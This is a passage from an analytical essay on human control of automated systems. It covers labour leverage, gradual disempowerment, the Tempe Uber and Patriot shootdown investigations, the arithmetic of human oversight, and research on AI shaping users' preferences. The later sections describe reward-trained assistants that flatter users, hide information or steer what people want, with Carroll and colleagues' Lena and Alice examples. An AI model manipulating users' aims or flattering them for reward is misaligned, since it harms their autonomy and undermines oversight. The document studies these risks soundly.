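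The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts. This is probably because people look harder at what the machine is going to do than at how it does it, though plans may just be worse than commands. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a related pattern, in which experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often when something seems unusual. They resemble the delivery company that leaves the steering to its drivers. This is a reasonable way to keep control as long as the commands carry out the plan, but someone who has stopped reading the commands can't easily tell whether they do.

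### Refusing to work

Labour can also give workers control, because they can withhold it. In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues that coal miners and railway workers won the vote and social insurance partly because they could cut off a country's energy by stopping work at a few points. Oil needed fewer workers and flowed through pipelines, which made such strikes harder.

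Workers have used the same power over AI. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew its contract. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI fired Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. He returned within days. In both cases, employees with no formal say over the goal changed what the company did. If machines depend on human work, as the critics say, then people seem to have some power over them.

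This hold is weaker when someone else can easily do the work. The Pentagon found other contractors for Maven. Sama ended its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early, and OpenAI still released ChatGPT that November. Waymo's assistants work at four sites, two of them in the Philippines, and if one site fails, Waymo's system automatically sends its requests to the others. Waymo built this for outages, but it would also reduce the effect of a walkout at any one site. A strike at all four would do more damage. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars requested confirmation at dark traffic lights that some waited in the road for an answer.

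Automation can even give the remaining workers more leverage, at least for a while. Suppose writing code takes 90% of the time on a project and reviewing it takes 10%. If a machine writes the code instantly and people review it at the same speed as before, the project goes only ten times as fast, because the review still takes a tenth of the original time. This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much speeding up one part can speed up the whole. The reviewers now set the pace of the project. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. This gives the company a strong reason to automate review, and once it does, the reviewers lose their leverage.

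### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues extended this worry from single companies to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could lose control of their future without any machine rebelling or seizing power. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people make explicit choices, such as how to vote and what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to work, fight, pay taxes and create.
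2. As AI becomes better or cheaper at these jobs, competition pushes companies and governments to use it. Those that refuse fall behind.
3. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them, and people have less with which to bargain.
4. Losses in one area cause losses in others. A company that needs few workers can spend its profits on lobbying for laws that suit it, for example, and the new laws can weaken people's position further.
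5. The result may be permanent, because people would have lost the means of reversing it.

Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose control when machines and institutions stop depending on them, which reverses the critics' argument. If they are right, this dependence has helped keep large institutions under human control, and a machine that needed no people would be more dangerous than one that relied on hidden workers.

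The main reply is that people who own or govern obedient machines don't need to be useful to them. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies treat them with care because they vote and the law protects their pensions. Citizens could likewise live on income from machines and keep their influence through elections. The Decoder reports that Anthropic describes a future of this kind, in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more while humans still choose the direction. Strikes matter because workers' aims may differ from their employer's. If machines reliably did what people wanted, nobody would need to threaten them.

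The reply is right that control doesn't logically require labour, as the passenger in the robotaxi shows. But it refers only to "people", and an obedient machine obeys someone in particular. Rulers have sometimes fallen because soldiers refused to fire on a crowd, and an army of obedient machines would remove that check while leaving the ruler in full control. Pensions and elections also rely on judges, clerks and police officers who are willing to uphold them. A society's machines could therefore be under perfect human control while most of its members had no control over anything that mattered.

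Oil states offer a rough test of whether governments neglect people they don't need, because a government that lives on oil can do without much of its citizens' work and taxes. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic. In a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found no sign that growing reliance on oil made them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy for decades before it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one. The evidence doesn't support a general law that people lose political influence once a government can fund itself without them. But even oil states need soldiers, officials and engineers, so they can't show what happens when a government can replace those workers too.

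## When human and machine failures cannot be separated

Even a government that owns its machines outright needs somebody to notice when they go wrong. Usually this is the job of a person watching a screen, and psychologists have known for decades that people do it badly. When the person misses the machine's mistake and somebody dies, investigators have to say what failed, and "human error" and "machine error" can both seem inaccurate. Such accidents appear to support the entanglement premise, because if nobody can separate the two failures, it is hard to identify anyone who was separate from the machine and controlled it.

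### The ironies of automation

Engineers often automate a job because they think people are unreliable at it. But as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), they can automate only what they know how to automate. The operator still has to do everything else, including handling emergencies nobody foresaw.

In a chemical plant, for example, software may run the process smoothly for months, and the operator takes over only when something is already wrong. The work is then at its hardest, and the operator has had little practice. An experienced operator makes a few small adjustments. One who is out of practice overshoots and corrects, and can't easily tell whether odd readings come from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsiness. The operator also lacks a picture of what the plant is doing. In plants that people ran by hand, operators would come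 in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture.

Watching a machine is no easier than taking over from it. Even highly motivated people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm helps, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some managers made operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task" if the company bought a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, since no person can then check each decision as the computer makes it.

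The problem gets worse as the machine becomes more reliable, because its operator gets even less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training. She suggested that operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift, or at least practise on a simulator, and that machines fail obviously, so that operators notice a fault before it is too large to correct. If a person has to check the computer's decisions, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. People shouldn't build a process that can fail within seconds unless they can also build a reliable automatic response.

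*The ironies of human factors* (2025), which takes up her argument, adds that engineers tend to treat variation in how people work as a fault to remove, even though procedures and automation would rarely work if people didn't adapt them.

### Too much trust, too little time

Automation bias can lead an operator to act on a false warning despite evidence against it, or to overlook a danger because the machine gave no warning. Psychologists use the related term "automation complacency" for watching a machine too little because it has usually worked. Both come from the habit of trusting a reliable machine without checking it, which is often sensible because checking every time wastes effort. But the operator is there to catch the rare cases where the machine is wrong, and in those cases the habit does harm.

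Elke Schwarz places automation bias among three limits on human judgement in *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a 2018 article on an International Committee of the Red Cross blog. The first limit is cognitive. People working with computers tend to use quick, automatic reasoning, which suppresses doubt and ignores missing evidence. The second is epistemic, a limit on what people can know. Software can use only what somebody has turned into data, so friendship or a change of loyalty may never appear on the screen. The operator may also not be able to find out how the software reached its answer. The third is time, because armies want these weapons for their speed.

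Schwarz doubts that people can make morally meaningful decisions under these limits, but some of the limits are easier to overcome than others. She accepts that training and experience could overcome the first, at least with machines whose workings people can learn. Another source of information can ease the second. The third is the hardest to overcome, because a longer pause defeats the purpose of a fast weapon.

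### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car running the company's own self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

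| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Labels her "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
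| 1.2 | Labels her a bicycle in the car's path, and holds off emergency braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Loses control to the operator | Turns the wheel |

"Design error" describes the first four seconds more accurately than "machine error". The software kept mislabelling Herzberg, a pedestrian, but a wrong label need not have been fatal. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was moving across the road. It also couldn't assign the goal of crossing to a pedestrian who was away from a crosswalk. Uber's engineers had designed it this way, although the company trained its operators to watch for people who crossed in the middle of a block.

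The one-second delay before impact was deliberate. The engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they programmed it to wait one second in an emergency while it checked the danger or the operator took over. It did not alert her when that second began. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard just to soften it. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other.

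"Human error" describes the operator's failure, though the term may be too mild. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, against company rules, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down. If she had been watching the road, she would have had two to four seconds to start braking or steering and prevent the crash. But the NTSB also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. About five months earlier, Uber had removed the second operator from its cars. The company had a camera pointed at her but rarely reviewed the recordings, even though it had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in under a year.

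The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and traced several contributing factors to Uber's poor safety culture. It also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement.

Any one of three changes would probably have saved Herzberg. An attentive operator could have stopped the car. Volvo simulated 20 versions of her walk with its own braking switched on, and the car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. That simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. In Uber's simulation of the crash with its revised software, the car braked in time. When any one of several changes would have been enough, nobody can say how much each failure contributed to the death, just as nobody could divide the credit for the missiles that the operator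 and machine stopped only by working together. But Uber could correct the failures one at a time. By December 2018 it had brought back the second operator, installed a camera system that warned operators who looked away, kept Volvo's braking on and removed the one-second delay.

### A Tornado over Kuwait

The air-defence crew in the earlier sections also has real counterparts. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued the automated features of 28 air-defence systems and looked closely at four that had shot down the wrong aircraft. One was the American Patriot, which destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait in the first days of the 2003 Iraq war, killing both crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

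The first failure was in the Tornado's IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a device on military aircraft that automatically answers a coded radio signal. It had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning. This was a machine error, made worse by a human error in the design of the warning light. The battery could also have recognised the jet by a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring unit because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, a delay that doesn't fit the label "human error" or "machine error".

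As the Tornado began its descent, the Patriot's software then classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The software applied its criteria correctly, but the criteria themselves were mistaken, and people had chosen them long before the engagement. They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and narrower criteria based on what Iraq was known to have might have excluded the jet.

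The crew then had about a minute to respond. They queried the track, got no reply and fired, as their rules for self-defence allowed. If they had waited, the jet's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. Firing was the wrong decision, but the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Ivor Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame".

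After this, commanders wanted a human to take a second look before anything fired. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist, recounts in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that they left the batteries in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made them ready. On 2 April radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare, and a battery fired at once because it was still in automatic mode. Its missile hit a US Navy F-18, killing the pilot. The officer's order to the crew had also, in effect, given the machine permission to fire. Here the failure does seem to lie in the interaction between human and machine, although a clearer switch or better training would have prevented it.

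Bode and Watts conclude that automation has left operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". They argue that control is meaningful only if operators understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, know enough about the situation, and can question the machine's output. Those are reasonable conditions, and the Patriot crew in Kuwait met none of them fully. But of the 28 systems in their catalogue, Bode and Watts analysed in detail only the four involved in disasters, so their study can't show how often crews prevent disasters. Distrusting a machine can also kill people. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. The ship's instruments correctly showed the plane climbing, but the crew believed it was descending towards them.

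### Tests of human oversight

Accidents leave reports, but an operator who catches a mistake usually leaves none. Researchers can count both in experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them improved on the people's results when people outperformed the AI, but worsened the AI's results when the AI outperformed people, presumably because people overruled it at the wrong times.

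The AI systems in those experiments are now old, and many of the tasks had little to do with supervising a machine. Researchers have since tested oversight more directly by planting errors in a machine's advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose with advice from a chatbot. All the doctors had taken 20 hours of training in using AI. Half got correct advice throughout, and the other half got advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored 85% on average and the second 73%. If the whole difference came from the three cases with bad advice, scores on those cases were about 23 percentage points lower. The training didn't protect the doctors, but they didn't simply copy the machine either. The chatbot was also wrong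 in half of the second group's cases, which made it easier to suspect than one that is rarely wrong.

The European Commission's own research centre ran an experiment that bears on Article 14 of the AI Act. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from a program. The professionals were as likely to follow a program that discriminated as one designed to be fair. They had the authority to override it, but that didn't make them notice a pattern of discrimination that is hard to see one applicant at a time.

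Oversight has worked better when people had something to check the machine against. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied people who checked whether an AI's factual claims were true, with help from a second AI. People relied too much on this assistant when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when they saw only the search results and evidence it had found. The most accurate arrangements used the AI's rating where it was confident and a person's where it wasn't.

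The largest success comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial of over 100,000 women (final results in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). For half of the women, two radiologists read each scan in the usual way. For the others, software scored the risk and marked suspicious areas, and usually one radiologist read the low-risk scans while two read the high-risk ones. Radiologists always decided whom to call back. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with the software and 73.8% without it, with no more false alarms. So people can keep the final decision and get better results than they would without the machine. But no group of women had software alone, so we can't tell from the trial how many of the software's mistakes the radiologists caught.

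### The arithmetic of a check

Suppose a machine answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 50 of them wrong, an error rate of 5%. A person then checks every answer. If the checker misses 10% of the errors, five remain, or 0.5%. People usually hope for this kind of improvement when they put a human in the loop, but it is realistic only if the checker has independent grounds for judgement. A checker who sees the same misleading data as the machine may accept 80% of its errors. Then 40 remain, and the check has reduced the error rate only from 5% to 4%.

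A checker should be judged by how often they miss the machine's errors. Overall accuracy can hide this, because if the machine is right 95% of the time, so is a checker who approves everything. Adding a second checker doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the machine makes 50 errors and the first checker accepts 80% of them, leaving 40. If the second also accepts 80% of those, 32 remain, but if the same blurred photographs mislead both checkers in the same way, all 40 remain. The AI Act requires two people to separately confirm a biometric match, and how much this helps depends on how independent their evidence is.

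A checker can also turn right answers into wrong ones. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *m* the share of its errors that the checker accepts, and *f* the share of its correct answers that the checker wrongly overturns. The final error rate is then

*em* + (1 − *e*)*f*.

If the checker who accepts 80% of errors also overturns 2% of the correct answers, 40 old errors remain and 19 new ones appear, for a total of 59, which is worse than the machine alone. This checker corrects 10 errors but has 950 chances to create one, so they help only if *f* is below about 1%. For the checker who misses only 10% of errors, the limit on *f* is about 4.7%. If the machine improves until it makes only five errors in 1,000, the limit for the weaker checker falls to about 0.1%. The more accurate the machine is, the more accurate its checker has to be to reduce errors, which is a numerical counterpart to Bainbridge's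 irony.

These limits weight all mistakes equally. If wrongly holding fire is much less harmful than shooting down an airliner, a crew may reasonably accept many unnecessary cancellations to prevent one wrong launch.

### Impossible, self-defeating or badly designed

The evidence that control is impossible is strongest for checking a fast machine's decisions one by one as it makes them. Hawley, after 35 years of work on Patriot, calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation". But people who couldn't supervise Patriot in this way still controlled it in another. After the second shootdown, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its permission, even in self-defence, and they launched nothing more in that war. The rule seriously weakened their defence against ballistic missiles, which often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission.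 The Air Force chose control over speed, a trade-off that Hälterlein and Weber describe.

A more general argument for impossibility comes from "normal accidents" theory, which holds that in complex systems with closely linked parts, small faults combine faster than anyone can understand them, so some accidents are inevitable. Its opponents point to organisations with excellent safety records, such as the US Navy's nuclear submarine force. Jeffrey Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, argues that both sides begin too late, after the military has started using the system. In 1991 a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers, because its software lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists had already written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the system for so long,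 although the soldiers who used it could have told them that crews did.

The Tempe crash is the best evidence for the charge that control defeats itself. Because a person sat in the driver's seat, Uber's engineers could treat her as the backup for the braking they had held back, while she was relying on the car. A human check can therefore make a system less safe if designers use it as a reason to leave out other protections. But Uber later had both a human and the braking, so the harm came from substituting one for the other, not from having a human there. The F-18 case is weaker evidence. The second look failed to prevent the launch but didn't cause it, since the battery would have fired even sooner without it.

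That leaves bad design, and most of the evidence from both cases supports this explanation if design includes training, staffing and procurement. Ding cites an estimate from a study of military aviation accidents that 70 to 90% of the decisions that matter for safety are made at the concept stage. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper by an American advocacy group, likewise treats brittle and opaque weapons as "design problems, not operator problems", and says that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system is in use. The organisation matters too, which is why CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the Army's policies for Patriot with the Navy's for Aegis, a similar system.

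Some people knew about the dangers before the accidents, though hindsight is a fair concern about the simulations in Tempe, since every accident looks preventable once its causes are known. Uber had already fired nine operators for using their phones. Hawley had warned the Army in a 1992 paper about running Patriot in automatic mode, and an investigator later told him that he had predicted everything that went wrong in 2003. The Army had instead cut its crews' training and experience after the first Gulf War. Since the shootdowns it has taught crews to question the system's labels, but by Hawley's account it still hasn't substantially lengthened their training.

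## When the machine changes what people want

The Patriot crews of 2003 did not want to shoot down friendly aircraft, and Uber did not want its car to hit anyone. Investigators could tell that people had lost control of these machines because the results conflicted with what people wanted. But a machine that influences people can remove that conflict by changing what they want. Critics can base the deepest form of the entanglement argument on this possibility.

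### The argument from shaped aims

1. People control a machine only if its behaviour follows their aims.
2. The usual way to check this is to see whether people get what they want from the machine.
3. People may get what they want because the machine serves their aims, or because it has led them to want what it does.
4. The check gives the same result in both cases.
5. So people who get what they want from a machine may still not control it.
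6. Intelligent machines shape people's aims so thoroughly that nobody has independent aims left to check them against.
7. So there is no fact about whether such machines follow human aims, and the ideal of human control is empty.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) supports the argument as far as step 5. It warns that defining alignment only as satisfying the preferences people express can't distinguish systems that respect people from those that shape "what humans come to want".

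Step 5 is hard to dispute, but it is only about evidence. We can't tell from a user's satisfaction whether they are in control, so we need some other way to find out. The critics need step 6 to conclude that there is nothing to find out, and that step depends on how much machines change people and for how long.

### How far machines move people

A small bias can grow as it passes from people to a machine and back. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition program trained on their answers then classified 65% of new sets as sad. The answers were so inconsistent that the program could improve its predictions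 by leaning towards the more common one. When the researchers trained it on correct answers instead, the bias almost disappeared.

A new group then judged 300 sets, each time answering before they saw the program's answer. They called about half the sets sad at the start and 61% sad by the last block of trials. When people learned from other people's answers instead, the bias didn't grow.

These people changed how they judged faces, not what they wanted. Glickman and Sharot also point out that it can be rational for people to learn from a program that seems better than they are. The result still matters for control, because goals depend on beliefs and nobody chose this bias.

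Political opinions are closer to aims. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side, and some had one that favoured the other. The assistants affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

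Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues took this further in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, with two experiments on 2,582 people. In one, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, people wrote about standardised tests in schools while the software suggested phrases in favour of the tests. Their opinions ended up more favourable to the tests than those of people who wrote alone, by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, or about an eighth of its range. About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. People who read the same arguments as a list before writing shifted less.

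In the other experiment, the researchers had recorded people's opinions weeks earlier, on subjects such as fracking and the death penalty. Again, people moved towards the assistant's side. Neither warning them about the bias beforehand nor telling them about it afterwards made a difference. Most thought the assistant was balanced and denied that it had influenced them.

In these writing experiments, though, researchers chose which side each assistant took. The assistants did what the researchers wanted, so one group of people was influencing another through software.

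*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) studied 200 American adults and found that those who thought through a decision with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini came to give more weight to values centred on themselves, compared with those given AI material they couldn't interact with. Nobody chose the direction of this shift, and the chatbots' instructions didn't mention values. The shift had receded by the next task. Machines can also change what people want from machines. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human for the next such conversation. They made that choice immediately afterwards, so this effect may also be brief.

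Step 6 requires a much larger change than these experiments found. A shift of an eighth of the scale is large for a few minutes of typing, but it leaves people's views mostly intact. The experiments can't rule out step 6 either, because many people use such tools every day for years, and small shifts might accumulate.

### When people can no longer take over

A machine can also change what people want by making the alternative worse. If doctors lose some of their skill while using software, they have a good reason to want the software, whatever they thought of it before. They would also find it harder to take over if it failed, or to give it up if they changed their minds.

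Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a loss at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics began using software that marks suspected growths in the bowel, on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 doctors, each with over 2,000 behind them, did without the software before and after its introduction. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648. Allowing for chance, the true drop could be anywhere from about 2 to 10 percentage points.

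Before they used the software, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients. After they began using it, the same doctors found them in 25.3% of patients on days with the software and 22.4% on other days. A clinic that compared only the last two rates would conclude that the software helped, though both are lower than the original rate. If the drop is real, the software lowered the standard by which the clinic would judge it. Similarly, a machine that shapes people's aims changes the standard by which they judge whether they are in control.

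The drop may not be entirely real, because the patients changed too. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Results fell most at the clinics that had done best before, perhaps partly because unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI software, while they used it and after they stopped. The doctors found growths of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of examinations before, 31.5% during and 30.0% after. Some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have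 missed a modest change. Pedersen and colleagues also suggest that the Polish results differed because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of skill may be temporary.

### A model in which preferences change

Engineers usually train AI systems as if people's preferences never changed. In the standard mathematical model, a Markov decision process, a system takes an action, receives a score called a reward, and moves to a new situation. Engineers try to find the rule for choosing actions, called a policy, that has the highest expected total reward.

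*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds the person's state of mind, θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s*′), which gives the score someone in that state of mind would assign to action *a* if it turned situation *s* into *s*′. An action can change θ as well as the situation. The system influences a person if their θ develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing.

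The engineers then have to decide which θ to use for scoring. Suppose Lena uses a service that picks something for her to watch each evening. She prefers documentaries (A) to celebrity gossip clips (B), and would score them 6 and 2. But one evening of clips would change her taste, and she would then score documentaries 3 and clips 9. The service can show her documentaries on two evenings, or it can show her clips on the first evening and again on the second, when she would want them.

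| Preferences used for scoring | Documentaries twice | Clips twice |
|---|---|---|
| Her earlier ones | 6 + 6 = 12 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Those she has at the time | 6 + 6 = 12 | 2 + 9 = 11 |
| Those she ends up with | 6 + 6 = 12 | 9 + 9 = 18 |

The service has done badly by her earlier preferences and very well by the ones she ends up with. If each evening is scored by the preferences she has at the time, documentaries narrowly win, but only because the example stops after two evenings. Over three evenings, documentaries score 18 and clips score 2 + 9 + 9 = 20. A service that plans far enough ahead would therefore change her taste. Carroll and colleagues prove that the same holds whenever there are two possible states of mind, the change can't be reversed, and the person's average score is sufficiently higher after it.

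They argue that some real systems resemble rows of this table. A recommendation system that learns from clicks scores each action by what the user wants at the time. Training a chatbot on people's rankings of its answers, as OpenAI did, is closer to using the preferences people end up with. The chatbot can then score higher by flattering people or hiding information from them. Planning only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem, because clickbait gets clicks immediately and the user's disappointment comes later.

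Sticking to a person's earlier preferences can also go badly. If Lena had first preferred clips, the service would keep showing them, and would try to bring her back to them if her taste began to change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that holding people to their current values can keep them from experiences that would have changed those values. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet. His assistant encourages him until he becomes one, and he hates it. By his earlier preferences, the assistant should keep him writing.

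A more cautious rule lets the system act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as having no system. If Lena would have watched documentaries without the service, this rule protects her, because clips score 4 by her earlier preferences and documentaries score 12. But it would also prevent the service from introducing her to anything she disliked at first but would later be glad to have found. Carroll and colleagues compared eight criteria, including this one, and found that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

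The table doesn't include Lena's reflective preferences, the ones she would have if she knew what the service was doing and thought carefully about it. The service has harmed her if these match her earlier preferences and helped her if they match her later ones, but we can't tell which from the table. Suppose A were the gossip clips and B the documentaries. Every number would stay the same, but many people would now call the service educational. That judgment might only reflect what they think of gossip, so it would be a poor test of whether Lena was in control.

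### Whose aims are they?

Defenders of human control can reply that human aims were never independent, and that the passenger who takes the chauffeur's advice is still in control. In Cavalli's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis calls the idea of a self beyond all influence "a philosophical fantasy".

This is a good objection to step 6, which requires a kind of independence that nobody has ever had. But it can't help Lena decide whether to object to the clips, because it applies equally to a friend's recommendation and to a program that searches for whatever will change her taste. A friend would usually be just as happy if she kept watching documentaries. An advertiser wouldn't, so the worry is older than AI, but advertising's influence has never shown that people have no aims of their own.

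Defenders can also treat autonomy as relational, meaning that how far people govern themselves depends partly on the people and things around them. Feminist philosophers developed this view against the ideal of a self-sufficient individual. Cavalli similarly sees autonomy as a process that comes in degrees and that some surroundings support better than others. On this view, we would ask whether Lena can still find documentaries easily, learn why the service chose the clips, switch the recommendations off, and talk to people who watch other things.

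A regulator could check most of this without knowing what Lena really wants, and the check could also reveal influence that she wouldn't notice. The writers in *Reactive Writers* (2026) accepted only ideas they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. Good surroundings make it more likely that Lena's new taste is her own, but they don't guarantee it, because she could have every option open and still drift towards whatever the service put first.

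On a historical account, whether the new taste is Lena's own depends on how she came to have it. The philosopher John Christman proposed in 1991 that a desire is a person's own if they didn't resist its development, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention to it, as long as nothing was preventing them from thinking clearly. Suppose we had told Lena on the first evening that the service would show her clips until she preferred them. If she would have refused, her new taste fails the test. If the service had offered to teach a gossip fan to enjoy documentaries, she might have agreed, as people do when they sign up for a course. The account can therefore distinguish the two stories without anyone deciding whether gossip is worth watching.

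It also leaves room for people to learn what they want. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) points out that people sometimes work out what they prefer only while making decisions, and argues that an AI system should respect the preferences they arrive at. If Lena had never seen a gossip clip, her score of 2 was a guess, and she may have been happy to find out it was wrong.

But the historical account has an awkward implication when people are grateful for a change they would have resisted, as when an adult is glad their parents made them practise the piano. The account is also hard to apply. Most people in the autocomplete experiments denied that the assistant had influenced them, so Lena's memory would be weak evidence of how her taste changed, and she would need the service's records.

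Others think that a desire's history doesn't matter as long as the person endorses the desire. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished an addict who wants to be free of the craving from one who is content to have it. If Lena watches clips every night and wishes she didn't, the service feeds a craving that conflicts with how she wants to live. If she is glad to be someone who enjoys them, it gives her something she wants and approves of wanting.

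A machine may change the standards a person uses to reflect on what it has done. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat more healthily. Because its training rewards her future satisfaction, the assistant soothes her worries about her health instead of helping her eat better, and she ends up eating badly and approving of what it did. Her approval would mean more if she gave it after spending some time away from the assistant and reviewing her original reasons and a record of what it had done.

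Such a check is feasible if the influence wears off. The shift in *Deflecting the Value Compass* had receded by the next task, and the Norwegian doctors worked about as well without the software as they had before using it. Someone who never stops using the machine, or whose friends all use it too, may never be free enough of its influence to make the check.

The historical and endorsement tests work best together. If Lena would have accepted the process and still likes the result after a break, her new taste is as much her own as most people's tastes are. If she would have refused and wants her old taste back once she sees the record, the service took away her control of her viewing, even though it gave her what she wanted every night. Since we can distinguish these cases, step 7 is false. When the tests disagree, as they do for the reluctant pianist, people will dispute the answer, but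 they also dispute such cases when no machine is involved.

Either test, though, requires knowing what Lena thinks about being changed. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly represent such a preference, because its reward functions don't score a move from one set of preferences to another. A service that records only clicks also lacks this information. Its figures would look equally good whether Lena had discovered something she loves or lost a taste she would want back.

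## Responsibility when control is shared

If a recommendation service has spoiled Lena's taste, she may want somebody to answer for it. But its engineers never chose any clips for her, and the program can't apologise. Philosophers have argued about such cases since 2004, when Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". He treats control as a condition of responsibility, so if he is right, a harm that nobody can answer for may be a sign that nobody was in control.

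### The argument for a gap

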